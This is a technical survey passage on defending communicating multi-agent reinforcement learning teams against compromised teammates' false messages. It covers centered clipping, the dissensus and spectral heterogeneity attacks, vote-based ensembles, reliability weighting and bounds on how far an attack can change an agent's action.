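Randomising the reference point makes the aggregate less accurate. If the reference point is exactly (4,0), the honest messages in the five-car example are all 1 away from it, so clipping with τ = 1 leaves them unchanged and one attacker can cause an error of at most 0.2. If the receiver shifts the reference point by 1 in a random direction, an honest message can be 2 away. τ then has to be 2 to guarantee that clipping changes no honest message, and the bound (k/n) · (d + τ) rises to (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6.

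Hiding the reference point does not reduce accuracy, and a receiving agent can do it more easily than a training server because it has no reason to send its aggregate to anyone. But under the threat model used here, the attacker knows the rule and reads all the honest messages, so it can calculate the previous aggregate. A hidden reference helps only if the attacker misses some of the messages or if the reference depends on something private, such as the receiver's observation. The receiver's own vector is not private if the receiver also sends it to its teammates, as in CommNet.

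Even an unknown reference point protects little against very long messages. If the attacker sends (0,1000) and the reference point is (1,0), the clipped deviation is almost exactly (0,1.5), and it would be nearly the same for any other reference point near the honest messages. So hiding or randomising the reference point does not lower the maximum push in a single pass. The receiver would also have to reject or shorten long messages, and a loose limit would not be enough. For example, norm clipping at a radius of 5 turns (0,1000) into (0,5), which still gives a sideways push of 1.47 after centered clipping from (1,0).

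### The dissensus attack

When the receiver uses its own vector as the reference point, as in ClippedGossip, each receiver has a different reference. A compromised teammate with private channels can send each of them a false message built around its own vector. The dissensus attack, which He and colleagues introduced, uses this to stop honest workers from agreeing. To worker i, every Byzantine neighbour sends

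x_i − ε · (sum over honest neighbours k of W_ik · (x_k − x_i)) / (total weight of Byzantine neighbours).

The sum in the numerator is the combined pull of the honest neighbours. With ε = 1 and no clipping, the false messages cancel that pull exactly, so the worker stays where it is. With a larger ε, they push the worker away from its honest neighbours.

Suppose a receiver has the vector (3.5,0), four honest neighbours that send the usual messages, and two compromised neighbours. All seven vectors, including the receiver's, have equal weight. The honest deviations add up to (2,0), so with ε = 1 each attacker sends (2.5,0). Each false message is 1 from the receiver's vector, so clipping at τ = 1.5 leaves it unchanged. Together the two false messages cancel the honest deviations, and the receiver stays at (3.5,0). With ε = 1.5, each attacker sends (2,0), which is exactly at the clipping limit,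 and the receiver moves to (3.36,0), away from the honest mean.

He and colleagues tested the attack on two groups of workers joined by one link, with the attackers next to the two workers at the ends of that link. The accuracy of ClippedGossip dropped significantly as the attackers' share of the weight rose. With a large share, the average of all the workers' models did worse than the average within either group, because the groups had effectively stopped influencing each other and settled on different solutions.

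### The spectral heterogeneity attack

The dissensus attack looks only one round ahead. Gaucher and colleagues show this by measuring disagreement as the weighted sum of ‖x_i − x_j‖² over all links between honest workers. When the steps are small, the false push that increases this sum most in the next round points along

sum over honest neighbours j of w_ij · (x_i − x_j),

which is the direction of the dissensus attack. It pushes each worker away from its own neighbours. Some of the disagreement this creates is short-lived, because a worker that differs from closely connected neighbours soon returns to them.

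Their spectral heterogeneity attack aims at the disagreement that gossip removes most slowly. The honest network has a pattern of disagreement, called the Fiedler vector, that belongs to its algebraic connectivity μ. It assigns each worker a number e_i, and the signs of these numbers usually divide the network into two poorly connected parts. The attack pushes worker i along

e_i · (sum over all honest workers j of e_j · x_j).

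When the workers form two groups of equal size and every worker has the same number of links to the other group, e_i has one value for everyone in the first group and its negative for everyone in the second. If the first group's vectors average (5,0) and the second's average (−5,0), the attack pushes everyone in the first group along (5,0) and everyone in the second along (−5,0), so each group is pushed directly away from the other.

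This attack disrupted the percentile rule but not CS+ in the digit experiment described earlier. It also did more damage than dissensus to two rules that discard distant vectors. Gaucher and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which the workers only had to find the average of their initial vectors. The groups started 10 apart, and the test lasted 100 rounds, with six random repetitions per setting.

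The attackers adapted the length, but not the direction, of their false vectors to each rule, so a stronger attack on CS+ may exist. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, higher training loss under the spectral and dissensus attacks did not always come with lower accuracy on new images.

A better-connected network also helps against both attacks. In a separate test by He and colleagues, the error of ClippedGossip grew almost in proportion to δ/γ², where δ is the largest share of weight that Byzantine neighbours have around any honest worker and γ is the spectral gap. Adding one random link between their two groups raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. If the same relation held in that network, the error would fall to about 29% of its previous value for the same δ. Robots with limited radio range may be unable to add such a link.

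The bound on how far attackers can shift the honest mean over repeated rounds was large for the team of six but is much smaller for larger teams. In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues derive such a bound for receivers that always clip twice as many messages as they have compromised neighbours. In a fully connected team of twenty with one compromised member, the total drift after any number of rounds is at most 0.85 times the initial spread of the honest vectors. With two compromised members, it is at most twice the initial spread.

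A shared broadcast channel would prevent attackers from sending different false messages to different teammates. With one group at (5,0) and the other at (−5,0), a single message at (100,0) pulls both groups to the right, and one at (0,0) pulls them together. No single message on the line through the two groups can pull both outward. The attackers could still shift the whole team, and the designer would have to ensure that all teammates receive the same transmission.

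## What has been tested with communicating reinforcement learning agents

No published experiment appears to have applied centered clipping or a Huber estimator to the messages that reinforcement learning agents act on. Searches of research preprints on agents' messages, graph-network policies and Huber estimators found none, but a test may exist in research on vehicles that share what their sensors detect, which the searches did not cover. The nearest evidence comes from other defences and from attacks, some of which happen to limit the size of a false message.

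Researchers have used clipping during training, when agents exchange network parameters. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) compares rules that include clipping around an agent's own vector. The task is Simple Spread, in which agents have to cover landmarks without colliding. Two of the agents are malicious. The vectors are parameters of a function that predicts future reward. Honest agents should come to agree on these parameters, as clients in federated learning do, whereas honest messages can differ for good reasons.

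*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also deals with parameters exchanged in training. It points out that false values within the range a trimmed mean accepts still bias the result, as they do with clipping. The paper instead has each agent relay what its neighbours sent, so a receiver gets several copies of the same vector by different routes and can compare them. This works against an attacker who tampers with a few links, but a compromised teammate can send the same false message along every route, and the copies will agree. Relaying would help to expose a teammate that sends each receiver something different, as in the dissensus attack, but the receiver would have to wait for a second exchange before acting.

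### False messages within a limited range

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing a clipped mean. In one experiment, nine agents classify a handwritten digit together. Each agent sees a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, moves it around the image for five steps, and sends 32 learned numbers per step. Each receiver averages the messages from the other eight. The experimenters clipped every number in the false messages to between −3 and 3 so that the messages would not stand out. If the receivers had applied the same limit, it would not have changed the false messages.

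With this limit, if honest agents' numbers lie in the same range, one attacker can shift each coordinate of the mean by at most 6/8 = 0.75. Over 32 coordinates, the mean can still move a Euclidean distance of up to 4.2. The team's precision fell sharply against attackers that had learned which messages to send. Against random messages, precision held up moderately well when only a few messages were false but dropped a lot when six of the eight were. The experiment used a single range, chosen for concealment, so it does not show what a smaller limit or a reference point would have achieved.

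In a second task, FoodCollector, nine agents search a two-dimensional world for food of their own colour and tell each other where they have seen it. The attackers are limited in this task too, because every number in a message must lie between −1 and 1. The undefended agents' reward still dropped drastically, and under the strongest attacks they sometimes did worse than agents trained without communication. Their policy receives the messages side by side, so this is not a test of averaging. But it shows why limiting a message's norm may not be enough, since the coordinates in a false report of food lie in the same range as those in a true one.

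Standen and colleagues show that the timing of small changes to messages can matter more than how often they alter the victim's action. In their traffic task with four junctions, the most damaging attack lowered the team's reward from −28.2 to −261.1 by altering messages in about three quarters of the time steps. Another attack changed the victim's action every time it altered a message, but the reward fell only to about −29 because the changes came when the action hardly mattered. A test of clipping would therefore need to measure the team's reward as well as how often the attacker changes an action.

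The same experiments suggest a simple defence for teams with a fixed vocabulary. The cars trained with RIAL had four valid messages, each a pair of numbers equal to 1 or −1, so any two valid messages were at least 2 apart. If a receiver replaced every incoming pair with the nearest valid one, it would undo any change shorter than 1. A compromised teammate could still send a valid message that is false.

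### Voting over small groups of messages

Sun and colleagues propose the ablated message ensemble, a defence that limits influence by counting votes instead of measuring distances. During training, the receiver's policy gets only a random group of k messages at each time step. During use, the receiver runs this policy on every possible group of k messages and takes the action that most groups lead to or, if actions are continuous, the median of each coordinate of the suggested actions.

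In the five-car example, suppose k = 2 and the policy outputs "go" when the average of the two messages has a positive first coordinate. Of the ten possible pairs, the six with only honest messages lead to "go" and the four that include (−20,0) lead to "brake", so the receiver goes. Sending (−20000,0) instead would not change the vote. However, an honest warning of (−20,0) would also lose by six votes to four, whereas the plain mean would have made the car brake.

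The guarantee for discrete actions requires the winning action to have more votes than there are groups containing a false message, so that at least one fully honest group must have voted for it. In the example, the winning action has six votes and four groups contain a false message, so the condition holds. Adding a second compromised car makes 15 pairs, nine of which contain a false message, and "brake" wins. Groups of one still work, by four votes to two, but then the policy never combines what two teammates have observed.

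For continuous actions, if more than half of the groups are fully honest, each coordinate of the chosen action is guaranteed to lie within the range that honest groups suggest. In FoodCollector, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs, and 15 of these are honest when there are two attackers. In a second task, InventoryManager, ten distributors restock three products, and two attackers leave 21 of the 36 pairs honest. In both tasks, Sun and colleagues trained attackers to minimise one victim's reward. With one or two attackers, the victim's reward stayed close to its level without an attack. With three, which is more than the guarantee covers, the reward was still higher than with no defence or with adversarial training, in which the agents practised against learned attackers.

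Some of this protection may not come from the vote. In FoodCollector with discrete actions and two attackers, a receiver that used only one random pair of messages per time step still did much better than an undefended one, although only 15 of the 28 possible pairs (54%) are free of attackers' messages. A policy that has learned to act on two messages may rely less on communication.

The ensemble's main drawback is that it loses information. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested it in teams of five and found that it performed badly even without an attack. They explain that following the consensus prevents an agent from using information that only one teammate has. Small teams also leave little choice of the group size k. If one of a receiver's four incoming messages is false, most groups are honest only when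 each contains a single message, because half of the six possible pairs include the false one.

Clipping a mean would still let a lone message move the aggregate a little, and it needs only one run of the policy per decision, instead of the ensemble's 28 or 36. But the ensemble's guarantee applies directly to the action, whereas the designer can derive a bound on the action from a bound on the aggregate only by knowing how strongly the policy reacts to the aggregate.

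### Weighting messages by estimated reliability

Yu and colleagues let the receiver judge each message against its own observations. For example, an agent that has already searched a location and found nothing can discount a message that places the target there. Their method, ADMAC, gives every possible action a preference score:

scores = base(h) + sum over all senders j of w_j · f(o, m_j).

Here h is the receiver's hidden state, o is its observation, and f turns a message into one score per action. The weight w_j, between 0 and 1, comes from a separate network that estimates how reliable the message is. To train this network, Yu and colleagues labelled about 300,000 examples, some with false messages. They counted a message as reliable if it gave the best action a score above the average across actions.

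ADMAC was tested with five agents in three tasks: a version of FoodCollector, a search for a stationary prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and a treasure hunt in which each agent knows where its own treasure is but only its teammates can collect it. The attacker could alter each message with a set probability, rather than controlling fixed teammates. Measured by the time steps the team needed, ADMAC performed best overall among four methods, which included the ensemble and adversarial training.

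When the attacker altered 30% of the messages, most of the protection came from the weights. Adding up separate scores without them helped only a little. A hypothetical error-free estimator would have done better still. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when a message contains information the receiver cannot check. The tests also did not include an attacker that learned over many episodes how to obtain a high weight, because every attack constructed each false message separately.

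A low weight reduces the effect of a false message but does not cap it. If the message changes a score by 100 and has a weight of 0.1, it still changes the total by 10. A designer could add a cap by clipping every score that comes from a message to between −c and c. Replacing one message could then change the difference between two actions' totals by at most 4c, even if the estimator were completely wrong. ADMAC's structure makes this clipping easy to add, but Yu and colleagues did not test it.

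### Repairing messages and training without them

Xue and colleagues built a filter in which one network estimates which messages are false and a second replaces those with an estimate of the honest version. They trained both networks on examples where they knew which messages were false. They tested the filter in a traffic task with TarMAC, a method in which agents learn how much attention to pay to each message. With up to five cars, compromising one lowered the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. With up to 20 cars, the rate fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and rose to 93.2% with the filter, although the last figure has a margin of about eight points either way.

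The filter was much weaker once the attacker could adapt to it. In the three-agent hunting game, Xue and colleagues froze the filter and trained the attacker again. The team's return fell by about 30% in the version without a penalty for failed catches and by about 20% in the version with one. They then trained a population of attackers and filters against each other. In the version with the penalty, this training raised the return against these attackers to 35.4, compared with 31.9 for a single filter. The gains were smaller in two combat scenarios from the game StarCraft II with two attackers in a team of four, where the return rose from 15.5 to 15.9 and from 17.0 to 18.4.

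These results are the best argument for combining filtering with clipping. A filter that has learned what honest messages look like can recognise a false message among only two, where clipping has no majority to rely on. But when the filter misses a false message, nothing limits that message's effect on the aggregate. Clipping after the filter would limit this effect, and an adaptive attacker would be the right test of the combination.

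Teams often depend on a few links, a different weakness that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) address in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*. With one existing communication method, 30% of the links accounted for nearly 70% of the communication. Ma and colleagues train an adversary to block the most important links while blocking as few as possible, then retrain the team against this adversary so that the team learns to use other links.

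The paper reports that, across four tasks, its method improved the robustness of two communication methods against learned attacks by 48% to 99% over competing defences. The training adversary only removes messages, so it does not prepare agents for convincing false ones. It could still reduce the harm from clipping, since a team that can manage without any single message should lose less when a receiver clips an honest one.

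### When a bounded shift cannot change the action

A limit on the aggregate becomes a guarantee about behaviour if the receiver's policy does not react too strongly to small changes. Suppose the policy computes a value for every action and picks the highest, and that a shift of length 1 in the aggregate changes each value by at most L. A shift of length ε can then lower the best action's value by at most Lε and raise any other action's value by at most Lε. The choice therefore cannot change if the best action leads by more than

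2Lε.

For a clipped mean around a fixed reference point, replacing one of n messages gives ε = 2τ/n. With n = 5, τ = 1.5 and L = 2, ε is 0.6 and the lead must exceed 2.4. The table compares this with other cases where L is also 2.

| Rule | Compromised senders | Largest shift | Lead must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 of 5 | No limit | No lead is enough |
| Norm clipping, τ = 5 | 1 of 5 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
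| Centered clipping, τ = 1.5 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Centered clipping, τ = 1.5 | 2 of 5 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Centered clipping, τ = 1.5 | 1 of 10 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

In the five-car example, suppose the value of "go" is twice the first coordinate of the aggregate and the value of "brake" is minus twice that coordinate, so L is 2. If the fifth car is honest and sends (5,0), one pass from (3.5,0) gives (4.2,0), and the value of "go" exceeds that of "brake" by 16.8. If it sends (−20,0) instead, the aggregate is (3.6,0) and the difference is 14.4. The car still goes, although the attack reduces the difference by 2.4, the most that the bound allows.

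The result is different when the decision is close. If all the honest messages and the reference point lie 3.7 further to the left, the aggregate without an attack is (0.5,0) and "go" leads by only 2. The attacker can then move the aggregate to (−0.1,0), which makes the car brake.

The receiver can check the condition while acting, without knowing which teammate is compromised. The bound also applies when starting from the aggregate the receiver actually has, so if the best action leads by more than 2.4 there, an honest message from the compromised teammate would have led to the same choice. In the close case, "brake" leads by only 0.4, so one sender could have decided the outcome. The receiver could then fall back on a cautious action or a policy that ignores messages.

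A reference point that depends on earlier messages weakens the guarantee, because past attacks may already have moved it. Suppose the receiver uses its previous aggregate as the reference point, and one of five cars is compromised in one run but honest in another. If the other four cars send the same messages in both runs, and those messages stay within the clipping radius, each pass keeps a fifth of the difference between the two runs' aggregates and adds at most 0.6. The difference never exceeds 0.75, so the lead has to exceed 3 instead of 2.4. In practice, the other messages may also differ between the runs, because honest teammates react to what the receiver does.

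The general theorem on centered clipping is too loose to help here. In the earlier example with one compromised sender in ten, its error bound was about 28, so with L = 2 the best action would have to lead by 113.

Some policies, such as CommNet's, draw an action at random from a set of probabilities, so they have no single choice to protect. If the probabilities come from a softmax, the standard function that turns scores into probabilities, the same reasoning shows that the odds of each action change by a factor of at most e^(2Lε) when no score changes by more than Lε. For 2Lε = 2.4 this factor is about 11, so an attacker could raise the probability of an action from 1% to about 10%, which may be too much if the action is to drive into a junction.

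Finding L is the difficult part. Multiplying the largest factors by which each layer of a network can stretch a vector gives a safe value, but it can be far too high. Trying many shifts gives a more realistic value but may miss the worst shift. L also has to cover every observation the receiver might make, unless the receiver recomputes L at each time step.

Even a reliable bound on each action may say little about an entire episode. For continuous actions, Sun and colleagues prove that their ensemble loses at most

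(ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P)/(1 − γ)

of the expected total reward. Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the honest range, and ε_P measures how much the choice between them can change the probabilities of the next state. V_max is the largest possible total, and γ is the factor by which rewards lose value per time step. With γ = 0.99, V_max = 100, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_P = 0.01, the permitted loss is 109, more than the largest possible total. A similar bound for clipping would have the same problem, since small differences can add up over a long episode.

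### How messages differ from gradients

The most obvious difference from the federated experiments described earlier is the number of senders. Those experiments mostly used between 20 and 500 clients, while receivers in these heard from two teammates in the hunting game, eight or nine in the tests of the ensemble, and at most 19 in the largest traffic tasks. One compromised sender out of eight is 12.5% of the total, which is more than the main theorem on centered clipping allows.

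A second difference is that an agent acts on each aggregate immediately, so it cannot rely on later rounds to correct a mistake. Many wrong actions are harmless, but an attacker that waits for an important moment can do harm by causing a single wrong action.

Honest messages also differ by role and purpose. Blumenkamp and Prorok start from a basic design in which all agents share the same weights, which suits only teams of identical agents. When agents have separate networks, the same numbers can mean different things depending on who sent them, and a receiver with another role may be a poor reference point. In FoodCollector, a receiver should not average messages even from identical agents, because there may be no food halfway between two honest sightings. Distance from the mean is therefore no sign of a false report.

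InventoryManager is an exception and would be a natural first test for clipping. In each time step, 300 buyers choose among the ten distributors at random, and each distributor reports the demand it observed. The reports are therefore noisy estimates of the same quantity, much like honest gradients. If the three products are equally popular, a distributor receives about ten requests for each, and its report is typically about 5.4 away from (10,10,10). A false report of (30,0,0) is 24.5 away and would move a plain mean of nine reports by 2.7. Centered clipping around (10,10,10) with τ = 10 would reduce that shift to 1.1 and shorten few honest reports. The underlying demand also stays the same throughout each 50-step episode, so averaging each sender's reports over time should help, as momentum does in training.

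The senders learn the scale of their messages, so the clipping radius τ has to match it. If training makes the messages longer and reduces the policy's sensitivity L in proportion, τ has to grow by the same factor, and the lead that the best action needs, 4Lτ/n for one compromised sender, stays the same. A small τ therefore does not protect the policy by itself if training has made the policy correspondingly more sensitive. To get the guarantee, a designer has to keep Lτ small relative to the lead, for example by penalising strong reactions to the aggregate during training or by rewarding larger leads for the best action.
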